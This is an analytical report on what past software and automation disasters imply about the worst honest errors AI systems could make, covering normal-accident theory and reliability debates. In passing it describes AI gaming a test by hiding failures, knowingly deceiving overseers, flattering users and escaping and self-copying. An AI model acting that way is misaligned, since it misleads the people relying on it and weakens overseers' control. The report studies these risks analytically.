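# What past software and automation disasters show about how large AI errors could grow

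## The question and the terms it needs

Since the 1980s, errors in software and automated systems have killed patients and airline passengers, nearly ruined a large trading firm, cut off power to tens of millions of people and led governments to accuse innocent citizens of fraud. Nobody intended these harms. They happened because, for example, a programmer overlooked a case or an agency dropped a human check to save money. The worst of the errors killed hundreds of people or cost billions of dollars, but none became a global catastrophe. The question is how much we can infer from that record about the worst honest error an AI system might make.

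Some conclude that honest errors by AI will stay limited too. Their reasoning, called the locality argument, is that nothing drives an honest error to spread, so people notice and correct it before it becomes catastrophic. Others reply that past software did limited damage only because people trusted it with little. Still others think the record is irrelevant because past failures, such as a bug in a radiation machine, did not involve software pursuing objectives. They expect the dangerous AI failures to come from systems that pursue objectives their makers never intended.

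Seven cases, or groups of cases, supply most of the evidence:

- The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave cancer patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s.
- Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour in 2012, when its software sent out orders nobody wanted.
- The blackout of August 2003 spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario after an alarm system failed at a power company in Ohio.
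- In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour while trading programs sold to one another.
- Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down.
- Welfare agencies in several countries relied on automated decisions that wrongly accused large numbers of people of fraud or debt.
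- Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks and rating agencies trusted risk models that badly underestimated how many mortgages could fail together.

### What counts as an honest error

An honest error is a harmful output that neither the system's makers nor its users wanted and that the system was not pursuing as a goal. For example, a translation app makes an honest error when it turns "take one tablet" into "take eleven". A convincing scam email that a chatbot writes for a fraudster doesn't count, because the fraudster wanted it. A program that hides a failed test from its makers because hiding it earns a better score doesn't count either. This is a goal-directed failure, in which the system selects its actions because they advance an objective its makers did not intend.

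An "honest" error can still be blameworthy. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, sort failures by how far people intended them. Accidental failures are those nobody could reasonably have foreseen, while negligent ones are those somebody could have. They classify the Therac-25 as negligent. They classify the flash crash as both accidental and malicious because they attribute part of it to trades placed in bad faith, so a single event can have both honest and dishonest causes. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, they also distinguish an error, a latent condition in the system, from a failure, which is an event. Ordinary English doesn't separate the two. Below, "fault" or "bug" means the latent condition and "error" means the harmful output.

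The closest match to this definition in the AI safety literature comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) divides the ways AI could do severe harm into four areas, according to what drives the harm. In misuse, the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, perhaps by giving confident answers that it knows are false but that survive human scrutiny. Mistakes involve no adversary, and happen because the world is complicated and the system does not realise what its output will do. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line until it burns out, because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.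 Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues add that the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

Most honest errors are mistakes in this sense, which Shah and colleagues think are unlikely to cause severe harm, but some count as misalignment. This is partly because the DeepMind definition uses "know" broadly. A system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training, whether or not the system could put it into words. If an AI system makes a joke about death to someone who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, so this is a mistake. A loan-scoring system that turns down minority applicants too often counts as misaligned, because the bias is inside the model. Under the definition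 above, the loan system has made an honest error, provided that neither the developer nor the lender wanted the bias, because a bias is not a goal. The wider definition also suits old software better, since the program in a 1980s radiation machine knew nothing and it would be odd to call its bugs misalignment.

The two terms also differ in duration. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a sequence of outputs short enough that society around the system stays roughly the same while the system produces it. This separates mistakes from structural risks, whose causes develop over so long that people could in principle step in. A benefits system that sends out false debt notices for years fits neither description. It runs too long to be a mistake, but it is hardly structural, because one agency could have stopped it by repairing or switching off one program. Leaving such errors out would remove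 some of the most damaging cases on record, so an honest error can last for minutes or for years.

### Choosing the past cases

Reference class forecasting estimates how a new undertaking will turn out from the outcomes of similar past cases, which are called the reference class. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid its foundations in 1979, and Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, applied their work to large construction projects. The forecaster picks a class of comparable past projects, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and then finds the new project's place in that distribution, without trying to imagine what might go wrong with that particular project.

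Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed between 18 and 30 months. When one of them asked the team's expert how long comparable teams had taken, the expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished after eight years. The members had taken the "inside view" by guessing from the details of their own project, while the expert's recollection of comparable teams supplied the "outside view". There is good reason to prefer the outside view for ordinary planning, because Flyvbjerg found that forecasts of rail construction costs were off by 44.7 percent on average and that transport cost forecasts in general had not improved in 70 years.

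Applied to AI, the outside view is that honest errors will do about as much harm as honest errors in past software, which killed hundreds of people at worst. This forecast depends on the first step, choosing the reference class. Flyvbjerg wants a class with enough members for statistics whose members also resemble the new case, and for AI it is hard to meet both requirements. The class of all software bugs is enormous, but nearly all of those bugs could at worst have spoiled a document or frozen a screen. Automated systems with power over many lives or large sums make a better comparison, but there are few well-documented disasters among them. Somebody who thinks advanced AI will resemble nuclear weapons more than payroll software will choose a third class, which consists largely of near misses, errors that could have caused great harm if a person, a safeguard or luck had not stopped them.

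Philosophers call this the reference class problem. To estimate the chance that a certain aeroplane will crash, one could use the crash rate of all aircraft, of that model, or of that airline's fleet over the past ten years. These rates differ, and the data don't show which is correct. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the problem affect the other leading theories of probability as well as the one that equates probabilities with frequencies. Forecasters still have to choose a class, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which breaks the forecasting method into five steps, describes that choice as partly an art.

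The outside view has a further weakness that matters much more for AI errors than for railway planning. Flyvbjerg grants that it can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that new technologies make a suitable class harder to find. A planner mostly wants to know the likely cost, so the method is still useful even if it misses a rare surprise. The question about AI concerns the worst error, where the method is weakest. It is weaker still if the harm from errors has a heavy tail, meaning that rare events are so large that they dominate the total, as a few bestsellers can bring in most of a publisher's income. The largest case so far may then be much smaller than the largest still to come.

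### What makes an error large or small

Whether a past case resembles a future one depends on what determines the size of the damage, such as delegation and exposure. Delegation means giving a system authority to act, and it is measured by what the system can change without a person's approval. A banking app has some delegation if it pays a bill by itself, but none if it only reminds its owner of the bill. Exposure is the most damage an error could do to the people, money or equipment within the system's reach. For the app that pays bills, this is the account balance plus any overdraft. Delegation and exposure need not rise together. A lift controller, for example, acts entirely on its own but can hurt only the people in or near one lift. A program that only makes recommendations has no delegation on paper, but it has plenty in practice if busy staff approve everything it recommends.

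Coupling is how quickly and directly a failure in one part of a system affects the others. On a single-track railway, one broken-down train holds up every train behind it. Coupling is looser in a town with side streets, where drivers can go round a stalled car. Electricity couples many services together, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) warns that a national power cut could set off a "domino effect" through water, communications and transport.

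A common-mode error is one fault that makes many copies or users of a system fail in the same way. It differs from coupling because those copies or users need not affect one another, which also makes it harder to stop by keeping them apart. In July 2024, one faulty update to a security program crashed Windows computers around the world, in airports and hospitals that otherwise had little to do with one another. The British government drew on that outage when it added "digital resilience failure" to its list of national risks. AI raises the same concern because very many people use copies of the same few models.

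A race condition is a software fault in which the result depends on the accidental timing of two processes. For example, two flatmates who each see that there is no milk may both go out and buy some, but if one had looked after the other restocked the fridge, they would have bought only one bottle. The same thing happens in a program when two processes read the same value before either has updated it. The fault appears only with certain timing, so testers can run the program a thousand times without seeing it.

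A containment mechanism is anything that stops an error's damage from growing. Examples include household fuses, automatic cut-offs, human operators, regulators and courts. They can take anywhere from a fraction of a second, for a fuse, to years, for a court.

### A scale of harm

People who write about AI risk mean very different things by "catastrophic". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, sets its threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AI model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. This definition excludes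 most unintentional errors, regardless of how many people they kill.

British officials would rate the same toll lower. Their register grades national emergencies on five levels, from minor to catastrophic, and the middle level, "moderate", covers up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve "catastrophic" for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and from which humanity can still recover. They call harm with no recovery "existential". Their figure of 800 million is 16 million times California's 50 people. Shah and colleagues don't put a number on "severe harm". They place the threshold somewhere between a fatal car crash and human extinction, and leave society to decide where.

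The scale below goes by deaths, in powers of ten.

| Deaths from one error | Name | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | small | a car crash |
| 10 to 1,000 | serious | an airliner crash; California's threshold |
| 1,000 to 1 million | disastrous | a great earthquake |
| 1 million to 800 million | catastrophic | the influenza of 1918, with 50 to 100 million deaths |
| over 800 million | global catastrophe | a tenth of humanity |

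"Catastrophic" thus begins at a million deaths, with a global catastrophe at the extreme end. To reach that threshold, an honest error would have to kill about three thousand times as many people as the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346. Other people would choose a different threshold. If it were 50 deaths, the debate would already be settled, because each of the crashes killed more than that. The locality argument would survive almost any disaster short of the end of civilisation as we know it if the threshold were a tenth of humanity.

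All the harm from one fault counts as one error here, even when it is spread over time. Official definitions can miss errors whose harm builds slowly, even ones that ruin a great many people. California counts single incidents, and the British government assesses "chronic" risks, which wear a society down over years, by a separate method from sudden emergencies.

Adding up deaths, money and wrongful accusations requires deciding, openly or not, how many false accusations of fraud weigh as much as one death. Governments sometimes combine such harms. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition of the British risk register, has officials score seven dimensions of harm from 0 to 5 and merge the scores into one, which is reasonable for deciding which emergency to prepare for first. This report keeps the harms separate to avoid weighing them against each other.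 The table covers only deaths, and the report gives financial losses in dollars and accusations as the number of people accused. No financial loss counts as catastrophic by itself, a rule that matters most for the crisis of 2008. If losing trillions of dollars did count as a catastrophe, and if the failure of the risk models was an automation error, that crisis may already be a counterexample to the locality argument.

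## The argument that honest errors stay local

The locality argument starts from the difference between an accident and an attack. A burglar tries every window until he finds one that opens, and if the owner fits a lock he tries the door. A storm breaks whichever pane happens to be weak. The owner sees the glass on the floor and puts in a stronger pane, and the next storm doesn't go looking for another way in. People who expect honest errors by AI to stay limited think those errors will behave like storms. Their reasoning has five steps:

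1. An honest error has no adversary behind it.
2. Nothing therefore selects its effects for spreading or for staying hidden.
3. The damage becomes visible, and visible damage brings correction.
4. Each correction makes the next error rarer.
5. Severe harm from an honest error is therefore unlikely.

A computer worm is written to copy itself from machine to machine, and its author will rewrite it once antivirus companies learn to recognise it. A payroll bug that underpays people who work nights doesn't copy itself into other companies' software. The workers complain when they see their payslips, and once a programmer has fixed the bug, it stays fixed. This is perhaps the argument's strongest point, because it means that repairs after accidents accumulate, while the work of defending against attackers never ends.

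An honest error is also unlikely to get past several safeguards by chance. Suppose there are five safeguards and each stops nine errors in ten. If they fail independently, only one error in 100,000 gets past all five. Those odds don't apply to an attacker, who can study the safeguards and look for a way round them. But the calculation assumes independence, and a common-mode error can get past several safeguards for the same reason. If the same AI model writes some code, tests it and then monitors it in use, one gap in the model's knowledge could cause an error that both the testing and the monitoring miss.

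### Google DeepMind on mistakes

Shah and colleagues argue that mistakes, their nearest term to honest errors, are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. When nobody is trying to defeat a safeguard, they say, standard safety engineering such as testing can cut the risk drastically. They think it has already made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely" and should work about as well on AI mistakes. They add that defences strong enough to stop an attacker should also stop an accident, and that industries in which accidents are the main worry take their own precautions. They make this argument in a few paragraphs and set mistakes aside for the rest of the paper, which is mostly about misuse and misalignment.

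The point about attackers is weaker than it looks, because an AI system that makes an honest error usually has permission for the access it is using. A password keeps out a thief, but it doesn't stop an authorised program from paying the wrong person. Shah and colleagues partly answer this, since their plan against misalignment treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, and restricting its access and monitoring its actions would catch many mistakes too. Informed oversight, another of their tools, would not catch these mistakes. It aims to let overseers learn everything the system "knows" about an output, including any side effect it is concealing. But if a system designs a new compound without foreseeing that it is destructive, it has no knowledge of the danger for overseers to uncover.

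Shah and colleagues also concede that the record of human mistakes looks good partly because severe harm is "a very high bar". A factory explosion that kills hundreds of people may fall below it, so many terrible accidents could happen without counting as severe harm. Safety engineering may have stopped mistakes that would otherwise have become catastrophes, or very few human mistakes could ever have done that much damage. Only the first explanation gives much reassurance about AI systems that control more than any one person does.

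The other concession is in their list of four ways to reduce the risk from mistakes:

- Make AI systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.
- Keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Shah and colleagues mention that American and Chinese leaders have affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Use a "shield", a separate system that checks that each action is safe before it takes effect. Engineers did this with an AI system that cooled data centres.
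- Deploy in stages, from low stakes to high, and fix problems along the way, as developers of self-driving cars do.

Does the second item make the conclusion depend on limited delegation? I think the fair answer is that it largely does.

Shah and colleagues present the ban as extra protection against a risk that is already low. They consider it feasible partly because there are few settings in which a handful of wrong actions could cause severe harm. But that number could grow, since an organisation may create another such setting every time it puts more equipment or money under one AI system's control. Like the ban, shields and staged deployment restrict what a system can do unchecked, at least for a time. Greater capability is the only item on the list that doesn't restrict delegation, and it probably increases it, since people hand more work to systems that seem reliable.

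The safest version of DeepMind's conclusion is therefore that mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm if people keep AI away from positions where a few wrong actions could cause it. The conclusion can still be useful with that condition, since a chemical plant is also safe only if its staff follow the rules. But it remains open to the objection that past software did limited damage because people trusted it with little.

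Shah and colleagues themselves name two areas where the condition might fail. In military work, competition could push governments to deploy AI despite the risk. In science, an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without understanding the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, which scientists have already warned about. A ban on extreme-stakes uses would be hard to apply to such research, because people might not know the stakes were extreme until the work was complete.

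### Narayanan and Kapoor on accidents

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest account of who would correct AI errors. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They want the firms that develop and deploy AI to bear the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They think market forces will give firms enough reason to do this in many cases, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to fill the gaps.

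Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these outcomes. The sample is tiny, and they admit that the consequences of Tesla's aggressive approach were not yet known. Their explanation is still plausible, because people can usually trace a crash to the car, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once.

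Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to be slow to use AI where errors have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as tools for assessing criminal risk, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in internal tests. But the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a sign that the doctor already suspected it. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. People noticed the error, as the locality argument predicts, but only after the tool had been used on patients.

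Narayanan and Kapoor suggest fail-safes, rules that give a program only the access it needs, and designs that let people undo what the program did. They doubt the value of having a person approve every action, because they think that in most settings the person ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor.

They write that the harm from poorly regulated AI accidents will fall "primarily locally", but they use the word differently from the locality argument. They mean that a country with lax rules will suffer most of the accidents itself, and so has little reason to join a race to the bottom. Their model is nuclear power, where the local effects of accidents provoked a backlash that held the industry back in many countries. Even if they are right, an accident confined to one country could still kill a million people.

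Narayanan and Kapoor list exceptions too. Competition might be so intense that the usual pressures fail, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. A company might be so large that its bankruptcy would come too late to help anyone. For example, they imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. That could easily be an honest error, and their remedy is to stop any company from gaining so much control, which again limits exposure. They also consider an AI agent that escapes and copies itself, but they treat that as misalignment.

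Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their general outlook without revising this part of it. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard. They admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves better at improving AI. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) says that they do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, but the subject there is misuse, such as attacks on hospitals and power grids. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) still calls the framework correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

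### What would count against the argument

Past cases can test some of the premises better than others.

| Premise | Can history test it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no adversary | No, this is true by definition | Nothing; if somebody wanted the harm, the case was not an honest error |
| Nothing selects the effects for spreading or hiding | Yes | An error that spread or lasted because somebody benefited from it |
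| Visible damage brings correction | Yes | An error that continued long after its victims had reported it |
| Each correction makes the next error rarer | Partly | A fault that came back after repair, or a repair that caused a worse one |
| Severe harm is unlikely | Only weakly | One honest error that killed a million people, or near misses that only luck stopped |

An honest error, by definition, involves no adversary. Researchers therefore have to classify each case by what people intended before looking at how much damage it did. Otherwise, they may be tempted to protect the argument by finding a culprit behind every error that spreads.

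An error can also spread when nothing drives it to. The faulty security update of July 2024 crashed computers around the world simply because they all received it. Cases like this don't contradict the premise that nothing drives honest errors to spread, but they show that the conclusion that such errors stay small also requires loose coupling and some variety among the systems in use.

The premise about selection is weaker for AI than for older software, because training is a kind of selection. Developers often train chatbots on the approval of human raters, so errors that please the raters can survive. Shah and colleagues describe a chatbot whose opinion of an argument changed depending on whether the user said they liked it. They suggest that raters may have rewarded answers that matched their own views. Training can favour such an error even if nobody wants it and the chatbot does not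 have flattery as a goal, and the users it misleads are unlikely to notice.

The premise that visible damage brings correction is the easiest to test, because investigators can often establish when people first noticed a problem and when they fixed it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves supply a possible counterexample in social media's recommendation algorithms. Critics have blamed the algorithms for many social harms, but researchers still dispute how much they cause, and companies and regulators have been slow to act. When an error does all its harm in a minute, correcting it helps only later victims, even if the error was easy to see. For severe harm this may be too late, and Shah and colleagues write that developers cannot wait for such harm to happen before deciding how to reduce the risk. Correction can then prevent a catastrophe only if smaller errors of the same kind come first and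 people have time to learn from them. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up its own development so much that people have very little time to react.

Errors can also become rarer per use but more numerous in total. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as autonomous agents enter complex systems. The five safeguards described earlier let through one error in 100,000, so if AI systems make 10,000 errors a year, one gets through every ten years on average. If corrections then make errors ten times rarer per use while use grows a hundredfold, there will be 100,000 errors a year, and about one will get through every year. A fair test of the premise therefore requires knowing how much people used a system as well as how often it failed.

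The conclusion is the hardest part of the argument to test. No honest error on record has killed a million people, but this supports the argument only to the extent that some past systems could have killed that many. Near misses are therefore especially important evidence. A near miss supports the argument if a safeguard stopped the error and counts against it if luck did.

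## The argument that software was trusted with little

Critics of the locality argument say that most software errors stayed small because each system could reach only one machine, one firm or one function. A faulty washing machine, for example, can flood a kitchen but not a city, however bad the programmer's mistake. According to this limited-delegation argument, the record would be much worse if people had trusted software with more.

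The argument that software was trusted with little is mainly about evidence. Suppose programs make a million errors, none of which could have hurt more than ten people. None of them could have killed a thousand, even if errors have a strong tendency to spread. The million cases therefore don't show how often an error kills a thousand people when it can reach that many. Only systems that expose many people to their errors can provide that evidence, and there are far fewer of them.

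Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, wrote that the AI of their time could do harm only with the power people put directly under its control. They suggest estimating the most damage a system could do by imagining that a hostile person has taken it over and is trying to do as much harm as possible. They expect almost all accidents to do much less damage than this, because few involve malice. Giving a system more power therefore need not increase the damage from accidents in proportion.

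Exposure can also be hard to estimate. Williams and Yampolskiy imagine a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. One engineer might say that the plant would lose a day's production after a fault, since the backup cooling would take over. Another might say that the plant could lose its reactor core if the backup failed too. Someone else might notice that the containment could also fail, and a meltdown could then harm millions of people.

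### How much software could reach

The argument's premise was plainly true of AI, at least until recently. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, wrote that organisations had mostly used AI in "seemingly lower-stakes settings", such as ranking newsfeeds, targeting adverts and recognising speech. Even so, AI had already contributed to false arrests, which they found striking. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, expected no severe destruction soon, because AI systems were specialised in single tasks that don't have violent outcomes. Both descriptions could stop being true as soon as people gave AI more to do.

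Perrow's 2008 draft of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* discusses a Canadian study of 347 failures that affected critical infrastructure between 1994 and 2005, about three quarters of them involving software. The failures disrupted communications, finance, airports and hospitals, but they set off no explosive or toxic substances, and most of the few deaths seem to have come from aeroplane accidents. This counts against a simple version of the limited-delegation argument, because people who let software into hospitals and power networks were already trusting it with a good deal.

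Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, had two explanations for the mild record. The first was that industrial control programs were in constant use, so engineers found and corrected their bugs, which is consistent with the locality argument. The second was modularity, which means dividing a system into independent parts so that an error in one doesn't reach the rest. In the published version of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) pointed out that even when about 90 percent of operating systems came from Microsoft, internet users had millions of different combinations of antivirus programs, networks and servers. He worried that firms were giving up this protection by linking their industrial controls to ordinary office software.

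In 2008 Perrow thought that a software failure might kill 1,000 people or more within "5 or 10 years perhaps", and in 2011 he repeated the forecast with the same time frame. Ten years from the second forecast was 2021, and the deadliest software failures on record have still killed only hundreds of people. This doesn't refute Perrow, since he offered the forecast only as a possibility, but it does suggest that software can spread through dangerous industries for a long time without the disaster that a leading pessimist feared.

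### Normal accidents

Perrow's pessimism came from a theory he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

His theory combines coupling with interactive complexity. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or understand at the time. When the interactions are linear, by contrast, a fault has effects that people can follow, as on an assembly line. Bianchi and colleagues give examples of each combination:

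| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loose coupling | most manufacturing | universities |
| Tight coupling | railways | nuclear power plants |

Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A university is complicated, but it can find a replacement when a professor falls ill. Railway staff can usually see which train has broken down, even though a railway is tightly coupled. When a system has both properties, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads before anyone works out what is happening. Each fault may be trivial and common, but if the system runs for long enough, some harmful combination will occur.

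Perrow's account of a telephone failure in New York in September 1991 shows how this happens. During a heat wave, AT&T switched from the public electricity supply to its own diesel generators, as it was supposed to do when the supply was overloaded. A wrongly set protective relay tripped, and the rectifiers, which convert the current into the form the equipment needs, failed. Batteries took over but lasted only six hours. Some of the alarms didn't work, and the three employees who monitored the power were at a class about a new alarm system. When somebody finally noticed, the staff couldn't switch back to the public supply because the rectifiers were broken. New York's air traffic control centre lost contact with every pilot under its control.

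No aircraft crashed. Pilots tried other frequencies until they reached a working centre, and airlines cancelled more than 400 flights. Perrow attributes the lack of crashes to air traffic being loosely coupled, since aircraft can wait or land elsewhere. The same failure would have been much more dangerous in a system that couldn't tolerate delay.

Two of the things that went wrong at AT&T, the relay and the switch to generators, were safety measures. Perrow thought this was typical. A safeguard is another part that can fail and interact with the rest, and it may encourage people to take more risks. Engineers added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan for extra safety. In 1966, it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A coding error on a Mars orbiter stopped its solar panels from turning, and the spacecraft entered a "safe mode" that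 happened to point its radiators at the sun. This overheated the battery and ended the mission. If Perrow is right, adding a sixth safeguard to the five imagined earlier might let more errors through, even if the new safeguard works well when tested alone.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this but think Perrow gave up too easily. The only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, or adding backups. Engineers can also remove a dangerous material, simplify a design or loosen the coupling, and none of these has to add complexity. Engineers also don't need to foresee every cause of an accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship. For AI, Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen between a language model and a car's brakes or steering. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024)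 lists limits on AI's autonomy, speed and role in important social functions. These remedies largely amount to delegating less, or more slowly.

A more basic difficulty in applying Perrow's theory to catastrophes is that it covers whether accidents will happen, but not when they will happen or how large they will be. An accident that is inevitable over ten thousand years hardly matters for a plant that will close in forty. Even the famous examples are disputed. Bianchi and colleagues say Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. But according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow himself blamed Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on serious management failures, and did not think the technology had made them inevitable.

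The theory applies to AI only if AI also meets its conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing this for a particular deployment requires an account of the actual interactions. Bianchi and colleagues thought AI was already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected several models. They expected that to change. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) already treats tight coupling between AI agents as a risk, since agents that trust one another may pass on an error without checking it.

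### Organisations with good records

Some organisations seem to run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study how. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group started with the US Navy's largest aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. These became known as high-reliability organisations.

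The Berkeley group found that the three shared some habits. The staff trained continuously, and during an emergency, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. On the carriers, one crew member watched what another was doing. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both the central control that keeps everyone working together and the freedom that people on the spot need to react quickly. The Berkeley researchers replied that it could, if everyone shared the same training and priorities.

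Dulac and colleagues object that most of the examples are easier to run than they look. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay its flights in bad weather. The good records of these loosely coupled systems support Perrow as much as they contradict him. The objection applies less well to Diablo Canyon, because nuclear plants are Perrow's standard example of a complex and tightly coupled system. But one plant's good record is weak evidence against a theory about rare accidents. Roberts also acknowledges that most of this research begins by choosing organisations that researchers already think are reliable. It therefore can't show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway.

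The two theories may be compatible if an organisation's reliability changes over time. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how a good record makes people complacent, and their daily practice slowly drifts from the written procedures. This does little harm until an emergency requires close coordination that they can no longer manage. On this account, high reliability is real, but an organisation can lose it without noticing.

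In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) argues that when AI is used in high-risk settings, the AI and the people around it must together function as a high-reliability organisation. This is hard to achieve, and air traffic control took decades to reach the standard that the Berkeley group observed. Far more organisations can run an AI model than can build a nuclear reactor, and Bianchi and colleagues doubt that all of them will be so careful.

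### Authority that follows reliability

People who accept the locality argument have a good reply to the claim that software was trusted with little. They can say that people usually give a system authority only after it has shown that it is reliable. An airline doesn't put passengers on an aircraft whose autopilot has never flown, and a hospital wants to see trials before it lets a machine set doses. If this is the usual pattern, the systems trusted with more will also tend to be safer. The limited authority of untested software is then one of the reasons errors stay small, rather than a distortion of the record.

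There is some support for this argument. Under Roberts's criteria, a high-reliability organisation must keep up its record to be allowed to operate at all. Williams and Yampolskiy note that technologies tend to have fewer and less catastrophic failures as they mature, because people understand them better. Shah and colleagues recommend staged deployment, which applies the same idea as a policy.

But reliability has to grow at least as fast as exposure, which is hard. Suppose one system fails once in 1,000 uses and can hurt ten people, so it injures at most 0.01 people per use on average. Another fails only once in 100,000 uses but can hurt a million people, so it injures up to ten people per use on average. The second system is a thousand times as dangerous even though it is a hundred times as reliable. To be as safe as the first, it would have to fail no more than once in 100 million uses.

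A trial run can't easily show that failures are extremely rare. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that, after *n* independent uses without a failure, one can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 100 million would therefore take about 300 million uses without a failure, under conditions like those the system will meet later. In one of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, a control system at a chemical plant works so well that the staff come to rely on it. Months later, a windstorm damages some sensors, the system keeps reporting that all is safe, and a cloud of chlorine escapes through open vents.

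Success can also weaken the safeguards. Arnold and Toner write that people often stop monitoring a system once it seems reliable, or fail to step in when they notice something odd. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes a concept from a study of the Challenger disaster and applies it to AI. When people break a safety rule and nothing bad happens, they do it again, until the unsafe practice seems normal. Mature industries built up their rules over decades, often after accidents, and AI developers have had much less time. Companies under pressure from competitors may also give a system authority before anyone has shown that it is reliable enough. So people probably do give authority to reliable systems much of the time, but they can just as easily give it to systems that only seem reliable.

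### Where the positions part

One of three remaining disagreements is whether the errors themselves or their surroundings limited past damage. If unintentional errors naturally tend to stay small, they should do so even in a system with wide reach. But if low exposure, loose coupling or an alert operator kept them small, they could grow once those conditions are gone. The best evidence is what stopped the damage in each of the seven cases.

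People also disagree about whether software errors do more damage when the software has more authority. Dietterich thinks more powerful technology magnifies mistakes, as a machine gun lets an angry man hurt far more people than he could with his fists. The locality side expects better testing and greater care to offset this. Ordinary software can't settle the disagreement, but systems trusted with higher stakes, such as those that warn of a nuclear attack, are a better test.

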